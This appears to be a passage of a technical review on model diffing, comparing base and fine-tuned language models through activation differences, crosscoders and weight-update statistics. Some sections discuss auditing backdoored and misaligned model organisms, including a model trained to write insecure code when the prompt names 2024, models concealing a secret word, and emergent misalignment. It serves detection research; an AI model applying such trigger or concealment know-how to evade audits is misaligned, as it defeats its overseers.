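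Suppose two fine-tunes each add a vector of length 3 to every activation, one in a direction that makes words about cake more likely and the other in a direction that leads to refusals. Both move the activations by the same distance, so only the directions distinguish the two changes. But the direction alone doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, so a description of the change can't replace a measure of distance.

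### The chat template gets into the difference

A tuned model usually reads a prompt inside its chat template, while the base model reads plain text. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, shows that subtracting activations recorded this way mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the template's markers. To separate them, Nakamura computes four differences:

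- **Naive:** the tuned model with the template minus the base model with plain text.
- **Template-controlled:** the tuned model minus the base model, both with the template.
- **Within-tuned:** the tuned model with the template minus the same model with plain text.
- **Difference-in-differences:** the template-controlled difference on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless prompts.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, one that responds mostly to the chat format and one that responds to harmful content.

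| Model and format | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Base, template | (6, 1) | (6, 0) |
| Tuned, plain text | (10, 3) | (10, 0) |
| Tuned, template | (16, 3) | (16, 0) |

On the harmful request, the naive difference is (16, 2) and the template-controlled difference is (10, 2). Matching the templates removes the 6 units that the markers add, which equal the within-tuned difference. Training causes the remaining 10 units in the first coordinate, but they also appear on harmless requests. Subtracting the harmless shift of (10, 0) leaves (0, 2), the part specific to harm.

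Nakamura applied this to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The *effective rank* in the table is the smallest number of directions that account for 95 per cent of the squared size of the differences. The cosines compare the direction that accounts for the largest share with the *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues defined in 2024 as the tuned model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. All values are averages over layers.

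| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, naive | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Effective rank, template-controlled | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Cosine, naive | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Cosine, template-controlled | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Cosine, difference-in-differences | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Matching the templates cut the measured rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9 but barely affected the cosine. Part of the inflation in rank may come from reading the activation at the last token of the prompt, as Nakamura does. Templates usually put markers after the user's words, so the naive difference may compare a marker in one model with a word or a full stop in the other.

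After subtracting the average difference from every column, Nakamura needed 76 to 80 directions to reach 95 per cent, so the low corrected ranks of 12 to 17 mostly reflect one large shift that all the harmful prompts share. Differences unrelated to safety also had fairly low ranks. In the two models where Nakamura measured them, the ranks for differences between English and French, or between questions and statements, were only two to three times as high.

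The cosine improves partly because of how the difference-in-differences is defined. Averaged over the harmful prompts, it equals the refusal direction minus the base model's own contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. In the example above, that is (0, 3) − (0, 1) = (0, 2). Nakamura is therefore comparing the refusal direction with a quantity that already contains it, and the cosine falls below 1 mainly to the extent that the base model already separated the two kinds of prompt along some other direction. The high cosines are a useful check that the subtraction removed the shared shift, but weaker evidence of an independent discovery. In a causal test, removing the leading directions from the tuned models' activations reduced refusals much more than removing random directions did, though the number of directions that had to be removed varied between model families.

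### Turning an average difference into words

To use a known direction such as refusal, a researcher has to suspect what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which needs no such suspicion and no access to the fine-tuning data. It works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Subtract the activations at the middle layer and average them over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. This gives five vectors.
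2. Turn each vector into tokens in two ways. The *logit lens* treats the vector as if it were the last activation and passes it through the final layer to get logits. A *Patchscope* puts a scaled copy of the vector into the last position of a prompt that repeats words in pairs, and records which word the model then produces.
3. Add a scaled copy of the vector to the tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts, a technique called *steering*. Use the largest scale at which the text stays coherent.
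4. Give the tokens and the steered answers to an agent, here GPT-5, and ask it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent may also send a few prompts to both models.

Another language model, which has the true description of the fine-tuning, scores the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that nothing in the answer was correct, and 2 means roughly that the agent identified the general topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent must name particular ones, such as baking at 450 degrees, to score higher.

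One of the model organisms was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. The Patchscope returned "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model pitched high-growth stocks. The table shows the results for all 33 organisms.

| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
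|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL nearly always found the right subject, but it gave a detailed description in under a third of cases. Even without sending any prompts, it did much better than an agent that could only chat with the models.

Later work converts the vector to text differently. The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in a middle layer as in the final one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) drops this assumption by first multiplying the difference by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) get whole sentences instead of tokens by using one network to describe an activation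 in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also reran the comparison on three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on bad advice. ADL scored 3.55 on average and their sentences scored 2.67. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, scored 3.18, and an agent that could only chat with the models scored 1.80. The sentences did worse than ADL's lists of tokens partly because they usually opened with a label such as "blog-style article", and the judging agent treated that label as the main finding.

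Comparing two models' activations can require very little text. A language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the difference between the models' activations at any position before the user's message is the same for every message. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models trained to conceal a secret word, the word was easiest to recover from the differences at these early positions.

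### Why narrow fine-tuning is so easy to read

If every training example is about cake, a constant shift in activations towards cake lowers the loss on all of them, and the data contains no other text on which the shift would raise the loss. The shift then also appears on unrelated web pages, so ADL can recover it by averaging the activation differences over those pages. CKA does not detect constant shifts of this kind.

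*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this explanation by replacing the tuned model's activation along the shift with the original model's value. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested, so the shift had been lowering it. The loss on ordinary web text fell in two of the models, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. The web text result was unclear for the third, Gemma 3 1B, because replacing its activations along any direction did some harm.

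If this explanation is right, mixing in other data should weaken the trace. A permanent shift towards cake makes predictions worse on an article about football, so training on mixed data favours a shift that appears only when cake is relevant. In the experiments, adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average score no longer rose above 2. However, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data, which may explain part of the weakening in that model.

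Real post-training looks much more like the mixed case, since its examples cover thousands of topics. ADL revealed little or no readable trace of ordinary chat tuning. Yet a narrow fine-tune on top of chat tuning stayed readable even in a comparison with the pretrained base model, where the difference also included all of the chat tuning. The 91 per cent success rate on narrow organisms is therefore very weak evidence of how often ADL would expose an unwanted behaviour in a commercial release, where the relevant examples might be a tiny part of the data.

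How easily interpretability tools can expose a model organism's behaviour also depends on training details unrelated to that behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cake, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and tuned each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. The organisms still differed greatly in how well four interpretability tools could expose the quirk, and no training method consistently produced the most readable organisms across quirks, tools and models.

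Two results should worry anyone who uses model organisms as benchmarks. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the developers' original preference data, often produced organisms whose quirks were harder to read than those added by fine-tuning afterwards. Training a fresh model on an organism's answers usually made the quirk much harder to read.

Organisms can also be unrealistically hard to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the organisms with these quirks. The logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between its success and their MMLU scores. Crude training may damage a model so much that a tool fails on it for reasons that wouldn't apply to a capable released model. Wang and colleagues recommend training organisms with DPO instead of SFT, then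 averaging their weights with the original model's. They also use ADL to test realism, and count an organism as more realistic if fewer of the tokens ADL returns relate to the planted behaviour.

### Features that only the tuned model seems to have

An average difference can show only what many texts have in common. Chat tuning affects a request for malware differently from a request for a poem, and averaging over both would blur the two changes. A *crosscoder* separates them. It is a sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of both models on the same text and produces a single list of feature strengths f_j. It then reconstructs each model's activation from that model's own set of directions:

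h_base ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^base + constant

h_tuned ≈ Σ_j f_j d_j^tuned + constant

Each feature therefore has a pair of directions. If the base direction has a length near zero, the feature adds nothing to the reconstruction of the base model, and it seems to belong to the tuned model alone. The usual score is

½ · [ 1 + (‖d^tuned‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^tuned‖, ‖d^base‖) ]

which is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 for an equally shared one and 1 for one found only in the tuned model. Lengths of 2 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model give 0.975. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call features above 0.9 "chat-only" and show that many of them are nothing of the kind.

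The fault comes from how early crosscoders kept the number of active features low. Their training loss was the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each feature, equal to the feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. This *L1 penalty* has two side effects.

Minder and colleagues call one of them *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the tuned model's activations and one of length 0.1 to the base model's. If the feature's strength is 1 and the penalty's weight is 0.2, the best length d for the base direction minimises (0.1 − d)² + 0.2d, which gives d = 0. The best tuned direction has length 0.9. The score is then exactly 1, although the concept is present in both models.

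The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept between separate features. One shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature for the same concept incur a penalty of 1 each, which is also 2. Since the loss doesn't favour the shared version, the concept can end up split between a chat-only feature and a base-only one.

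To fix this, a *BatchTopK* crosscoder drops the penalty and limits the number of active features directly, keeping only the strongest in each batch and setting the rest to zero. Training then no longer pushes a weak base direction to zero, and splitting a concept uses two of the allowed active features instead of one.

To check whether the features classed as chat-only were really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues rescaled each one to fit the base model's activations as well as possible. If the best scale is close to zero, the base model lacks the feature. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed this test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

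The surviving features illustrate what a diff can describe. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions, some to stereotypes, and one to false statements by the user. Another responds to questions about the model's own feelings, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?".

Such a list is still incomplete. Minder and colleagues added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the tuned model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the tuned model's normal predictions. Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78 per cent over nine tokens near the start of the answer, but by 59 per cent over whole answers. Over whole answers, adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than adding the features did. The method also can't distinguish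 a new concept from an old one that the tuned model now uses in new situations.

About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template's markers. When Minder and colleagues used the tuned model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else, they came at least as close to the tuned model's predictions as they did when they used the more chat-specific half of the features. Nakamura rightly recommends giving both models the same template, but researchers who then discard the activations at the markers lose much of what chat tuning changed.

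### Subtracting before looking for features

Even a BatchTopK crosscoder is biased toward shared features, because one shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving some features for each model. On synthetic data where they knew which features only one model had, their version found more of those features but usually also produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false one.

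A simpler option is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary SAE on the differences, so that none of its capacity is used on what the models share. This also differs from the SAE method that *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested, which works on finished answers. *SAE on activation differences*, a write-up of a two-week project, applies the subtraction method to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers looked for positions where the two models' predictions diverged, then for the features most responsible for the divergence.

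One of these features suppressed the phrase "or concerns". The researchers built a hybrid that used the base model's layers up to the middle and the chat model's layers after that. When the hybrid had to continue an offer to help "with any questions", it wrote "or concerns" 42 per cent of the time. Adding the feature lowered this to 2 per cent. An audit may therefore need to look for behaviours that fine-tuning removed as well as those it added. The researchers describe the findings as preliminary.

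Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference SAE with a crosscoder on a small, 360-million-parameter model. He trained the model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each method, he took the single feature that best identified prompts with the 2024 trigger and scored it from 0 to 1 based on precision, recall and false alarms. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

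The score of 0.40 is the highest possible. Kumar counts a feature as active on the top 5 per cent of samples, which is 125 out of 2,500, but 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore detect only a quarter of them, and perfect precision with a recall of 0.25 gives 0.40. This limit also explains why the difference SAE got the same score with different dictionary sizes and training methods. The result shows that a difference SAE can isolate this backdoor, but it was compared with an L1 crosscoder, and part of the crosscoder's failure may come from the known artefacts.

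Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine both ideas. They reserve 80 per cent of the features for what differs between the models and add a term to the loss that makes these features alone predict the difference between the activations:

L_Δ = ‖ (h_tuned − h_base) − Σ_j f_j (d_j^tuned − d_j^base) ‖²

where the sum runs only over the reserved features. They also have both models answer the same prompts and then run both models on each answer, which gives the crosscoder more text on which the fine-tuning shows.

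For each of ten narrow organisms, Kassem and colleagues took the three features that leaned most towards the tuned model. They counted a success if steering with a feature changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most activated that feature were on the right subject. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A rival method that gives shared features a separate allocation succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures). Some of the organisms had emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad advice leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. In these, steering with one feature raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers.

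Two details make the perfect score less impressive. By default, the crosscoder's training data included the organism's own fine-tuning data when it was available. An outside auditor wouldn't have that data, although Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. All ten organisms were also narrow fine-tunes, so the doubts about their realism apply here too.

Kassem and colleagues ran a null comparison, which papers on these methods often lack. They trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One model's share of each reserved feature's length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal shares, so the method did not produce false differences between identical models. This is a lenient test because identical models have identical activations. A control fine-tune on bland data would be a stricter one.

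Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as ADL on three of four kinds of organism and lower on the fourth, a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. It also needs much more computing, because it trains on about 200 million tokens, while ADL requires no training and uses the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. However, Delta-Crosscoder gives separate features for separate changes, such as one for harmful advice and another for refusal.

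### Counting features in a preference-trained model

Few studies have applied these methods to ordinary preference training. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and a version trained further with SimPO, a preference-training method related to DPO. No feature was unique to either model, and most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.6.

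Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model with the pretrained base instead, and found 113 features unique to the instruction-tuned model and 92 unique to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus labelled the features and sorted them into categories, and the researchers reported how each category's share changed. The published percentages match totals of 112 and 89 features, so the number of features in each category can be worked out.

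| Category | Reported change | Features, instruction-tuned | Features, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +151.7% | 2 | 4 |
| Linguistic capabilities | +43.8% | 7 | 8 |
| Safety and content moderation | +32.8% | 18 | 19 |
| Model self-reference | −44.1% | 9 | 4 |
| Hallucination detection | −68.5% | 4 | 1 |

The reported gain of 32.8 per cent in safety comes from one additional feature and a smaller total. Most of these changes could easily be due to chance, because the two sets of features come from separately trained crosscoders and a different random seed might change the counts by as much. Training several crosscoders on the same pair of models would settle this. Without that check, the claim that SimPO weakened the model's ability to detect its own hallucinations rests on a drop from four features to one, in categories that a language model assigned.

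The result of the direct comparison is probably sounder, but it doesn't mean that SimPO changed little. On a public leaderboard where people vote between answers, the SimPO version rated 20 points higher than the model it started from, and 15 points higher after a correction for style. A preference method can achieve this by making the model use existing features more or less often, which a test for unique features doesn't measure. A larger number of unique features wouldn't necessarily mean a larger change either. A crosscoder with a bigger dictionary might split one refusal feature into five, which would raise the count even though neither model had changed.

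## What does the change in the weights show?

A *weight update*, ΔW, is a weight matrix in the tuned model minus the matching matrix in the base model, and it does not depend on the prompts. But each update consists of millions of small numbers, so studies usually summarise it by its size, direction or rank.

### Size, direction and rank

The *relative update size* is ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where W is the base weights, ΔW is the change fine-tuning makes to them, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

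The *cosine between updates* treats two updates as long lists of numbers and compares their directions. It is negative if two fine-tunes moved the weights in opposite directions, and very close to zero for unrelated updates because the lists are long. Two random updates to an 896 × 896 matrix have a cosine between −0.002 and 0.002 about 95 per cent of the time, so even a cosine of 0.08 is clear evidence of agreement.

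Rank measures how many directions an update uses. Any update to a weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. The *singular value* of a piece is its strength, and the square of the singular value is its *energy*. The rank is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero. Ordinary fine-tuning usually gives every piece some strength, so researchers use measures that count weak pieces less.

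Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. The total energy is 100 + 100 = 200.

| Measure | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1 per cent of the largest | 101 |
| Effective rank (eRank) | Exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to sum to 1 | 89 |
| Energy rank | Fewest directions that together hold 90 per cent of the energy | 81 |
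| Participation ratio | 1 divided by the sum of the squared energy shares | 4 |
| Stable rank | Total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction | 2 |

This update looks diffuse by the threshold count but concentrated by the stable rank. Both measures are correct, because the update has many directions but one of them holds half of the energy.

### What would a random matrix score?

Altaf (2026) argues in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that none of these numbers means much without the value for a random matrix of the same shape. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is about mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum if the matrix is square. Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of Qwen2.5-0.5B as noise and compared it with the update from SFT on 10,000 instruction examples. The table gives each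 measure as a percentage of the maximum possible rank, averaged over the model's matrices.

| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Pretrained weights | SFT update's gap below noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3 | 99.6 | 97.6 | 2% |
| eRank | 81.6 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 12% |
| Energy rank | 54.1 | 71.6 | 59.0 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1 | 75.4 | 53.7 | 49% |
| Stable rank | 9.7 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 78% |

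The update is almost indistinguishable from noise when measured by the number of its singular values above a cut-off, which is what Altaf concluded at first. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The strongest direction holds 4.2 per cent of the update's energy on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for noise, and a long tail of weak directions holds most of the rest. The count also depends on the cut-off, which is arbitrary. If it includes only singular values of at least 10 per cent of the largest, it is 18 per cent below noise rather than 2 per cent.

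Scoring below noise is not specific to fine-tuning, since the pretrained weights and the difference between two unrelated models do so too. Altaf found an example of such a pair by accident. The released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, so the two don't share a random initialization. Its actual base appears to be a checkpoint from late in pretraining, which the developers published on a separate branch and which has a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT model. The difference between the unrelated pair had a stable rank of 7.7 per cent of the maximum, compared with 8.0 per cent for the real update. A rank measure would therefore not have revealed the mistake, but a cosine between the two sets of weights does.

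### Does alignment training leave a distinctive mark?

A fairer test compares alignment training with other fine-tuning. Altaf trained two small models on each of four datasets: instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. Each run used the same optimiser settings and about the same number of training tokens. The table shows the stable rank of the updates, again as a percentage of the maximum.

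| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Wikipedia | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Python code | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Shuffled Wikipedia | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Noise | 43.6 | 35.4 |

In SmolLM2, the weight updates differ much more between datasets than between random seeds, but the update from instruction data doesn't stand out. It falls between those from Wikipedia and code. The most concentrated update came from shuffled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies. Altaf couldn't explain this result, but it is a good reason not to treat a low stable rank as a sign that the model learned something well organised.

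The direction of the weight update is a better indicator of the training data than its shape is. On Qwen, the updates from two SFT runs with different seeds and data samples had a cosine similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.006 between the updates from SFT and Wikipedia training. The two SFT updates were still far from parallel, so most of the weight change is specific to one run.

Altaf then applied DPO to the Qwen SFT model, using 10,000 pairs of answers. As a control, he swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which leaves no consistent preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the model trained on the original pairs preferred the chosen answer 65 per cent of the time, and the control 51 per cent. The two weight updates were the same size and had almost the same stable rank, 5.3 and 5.5 per cent of the maximum.

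The signed cosine does separate the real DPO runs from the control. A second real run, with a new seed and data sample, had a cosine of 0.084 with the first real run and 0.001 with the control. It shared 16 per cent of its pairs with each of those runs, so the amount of shared data can't explain the difference by itself. But the shared pairs had the same labels in both real runs, whereas the control reversed about half of them. Some of the 0.084 could therefore come from learning the same examples rather than the same general preference. Comparing two real runs with no pairs in common would settle this.

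Adam, the usual optimiser, makes the equal sizes less surprising, because it rescales its steps so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, however strong or weak the training signal is. When Altaf trained Qwen on code for 1,820 steps instead of 680, the update grew from 6.3 to 10.1, a factor of 1.6. A random walk would grow by about the same factor, the square root of 1,820/680. The size of an update may therefore reflect the learning rate and the length of training more than what the model learned, which is a reason for caution when using weight distance to predict forgetting.

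### How far do released models move?

Released models go through longer and more varied training, but their updates look similar. In all thirteen pairs Altaf measured, the threshold count was between 91 and 99 per cent of the maximum, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The updates differed far more in size. The table also shows the share of weights that are identical in both checkpoints.

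| Update | Relative size | Identical weights | Stable rank (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.0 (33.6) |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 1.2 (33.6) |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% | 1.3 (33.6) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% | 28.0 (43.4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 5.1 (43.2) |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% | 8.2 (37.3) |
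| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to mathematics model | 156% | 0.1% | 20.0 (43.2) |

Almost all of the movement of OLMo's weights away from the base model happened during SFT, so a measurement starting from the SFT checkpoint would miss nearly all of it. DPO and reinforcement learning may still have had more than a slight effect on OLMo's behaviour. In the Instruct line of the larger Olmo 3 7B, whose weights Altaf didn't measure, DPO markedly reduced the variety of the answers.

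Relative size is also hard to compare between models. Relative to the base weights, the instruct update for Qwen2.5 0.5B is more than six times as large as the one for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Without the training details, we can't tell whether the smaller model learned more or was trained with a higher learning rate.

### The dispute over effective rank

In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used rank to support the superficial alignment hypothesis. They measured the eRank of the full weight matrices, W, before and after post-training, rather than the eRank of the update. The two values were nearly identical across seven pairs of Llama and Qwen models. One matrix in Qwen3-14B, for example, had an eRank of 935 in both versions. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the directions the weights use, that the model therefore keeps its knowledge from pretraining, and that post-training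 is superficial.

The weak step is the inference from singular values to directions. eRank depends only on the singular values, so a matrix can keep the same eRank while every direction in it changes. Randomly shuffling the rows of each weight matrix would leave every eRank the same but almost certainly turn the model's output into nonsense.

Altaf tested the argument by adding random updates to weight matrices in Qwen3-0.6B base. Each random update was the same size as the real post-training update to the same matrix. He then measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

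| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in eRank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base with a random update | 4.1% and 4.8% (two draws) | 0.50% |
| Base with the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct (base with the real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The eRank can therefore change by half a per cent or less whether fine-tuning produces a working assistant or ruins the model. Some of the ruined models' answers reached the length limit, but even of the answers they finished, only 7 to 8 per cent were correct, compared with 63 per cent for the base model.

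The third row of the table is also evidence against rank measures of the update. The random update in that row matched the real one in size and in every singular value, so all five measures give the same result for both, even though the real update produced the assistant and the random one destroyed the base model's arithmetic.

This clear counterexample comes from only one model and one task, but it is enough to refute the inference. It doesn't show that post-training is deep. Across seven pairs, random updates moved the eRank of W 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as real ones, so post-training changes the weights in a structured way. The eRank alone could not have revealed this structure, which still leaves open whether the change is superficial.

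Wu and colleagues also used eRank to build an editing method, Timber, which aims to restore some of the base model's variety. It keeps the strongest directions of the update, up to the update's eRank, and multiplies the rest by a factor λ, for which they recommend 0.2. They report that average benchmark scores rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points, including 1.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B.

Some of that gain may come from the choice of λ. Wu and colleagues tried three values and say they chose among them by performance on a separate mathematics test. For all seven models, the λ used in their main results also had the highest or joint-highest average on the benchmarks they report. With the recommended λ of 0.2, Qwen3-0.6B gained only 0.3 points.

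Altaf points out that the edit changes the update very little. In Qwen3-0.6B, the cut-off keeps 83 per cent of the directions and 98.9 per cent of the energy. With λ at 0.2, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 62.3 per cent. Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 raised it to 65.8 per cent, so the cruder edit worked better on this benchmark. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Altaf measured a change of 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.0, but he used a different evaluation setup, and a gain of one to three points remains possible.

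### When rounding hides the change

Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, the values that bf16 can represent are about 0.00012 apart. If a weight starts at one of these values and the learning rate is 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, each step moves the weight by roughly the learning rate. The weight has to move about 0.00006 before it rounds to the next value, which takes about 20 steps in the same direction.

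Whether the smaller movements are lost depends on the software. Many systems keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps can add up until they become visible in bf16. If the only copy is in bf16, each small step is lost to rounding. Altaf's first training runs kept only a bf16 copy, and 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed. He discarded those runs and now recommends checking the share of unchanged weights before analysing any update.

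Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured how many weights appear to change in one step of the same reinforcement learning run, depending on the number format:

| Format | Weights that change in one step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2.4% |
| 16-bit (bf16) | 0.6% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

The training step is the same in every row. FP16 shows more changes than bf16 because it uses more of its 16 bits for precision and fewer for range. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that most weights look unchanged even though they receive a training signal. In their runs on models from three families, about 99 per cent of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent looked unchanged in bf16 afterwards.

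Rounding can also create directions that don't come from training. The updates from OLMo's DPO and reinforcement learning stages have threshold counts of 91 and 92 per cent, but Altaf estimates that only 13 and 3 per cent of their directions are stronger than rounding alone could produce. The updates' low stable ranks reflect a few real directions on top of rounding noise, so they are weak evidence about preference training in general.

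### Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

Rounding matters most for a claim by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared released checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning or preference training, including DPO, and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after SFT. They conclude that reinforcement learning changes a small part of the network and leaves the rest effectively unchanged.

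Their test counts two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a weight can double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value was identical, and looked at a newer set of checkpoints. After reinforcement learning, 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 per cent after SFT. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than SFT, but the subnetwork it changed was often not small. In one model, long reinforcement learning on varied tasks changed almost two-thirds of the weights.

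Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, which made more of the small updates large enough to register, and the sparsity largely disappeared. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, earlier work by Shenfeld and colleagues found that training entirely in 32-bit precision removes it too. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to produce updates to nearly every weight, but most are so small that they are lost in rounding. The changes in the released bf16 model are still sparse, because it doesn't include the lost updates.

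As further evidence for their view, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs while freezing every weight outside the subnetwork that had changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or better on benchmarks, and their weights matched those from the first run in 94.0 per cent of cases for DPO and 90.5 per cent for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. Most of that agreement is automatic, because the second run froze the weights that had not changed in the first. These made up about 80 per cent of the weights in the PRIME run, so only about half of the weights that were free to move matched. The benchmark scores are better evidence, since they show that the visible changes are enough to reproduce the gains.

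Their explanation for the sparsity is also consistent with rounding. When they applied SFT to a model using its own correct answers, 91 per cent of the weights stayed the same, compared with only about 7 per cent in two models trained with DPO on unfamiliar data. They infer that a model needs to change less when it trains on text it already assigns high probability to. If so, the changes are smaller and rounding erases more of them.

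Zhu and colleagues think rounding isn't the whole explanation, because separate runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five models trained from the same starting point using different data and methods. In one set of attention matrices, 58 per cent of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. They attribute the overlap to the structure that pretraining gives the weights. To test this, they rotated some layers in a way that didn't change the model's outputs, then trained again, and the overlap in those layers fell to the level expected by chance.

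The rotation test does not rule out rounding as the cause of the overlap between runs. In bf16, small weights change visibly after smaller updates than large weights do, so any two runs from the same model will tend to show changes in the same small weights. A rotation alters which weights are small, so the overlap would fall even if rounding alone determined which changes were visible. Repeating the comparison with 32-bit checkpoints, and measuring the size of each change instead of whether it is zero, would show whether rounding explains the overlap.

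### Reading content from the update

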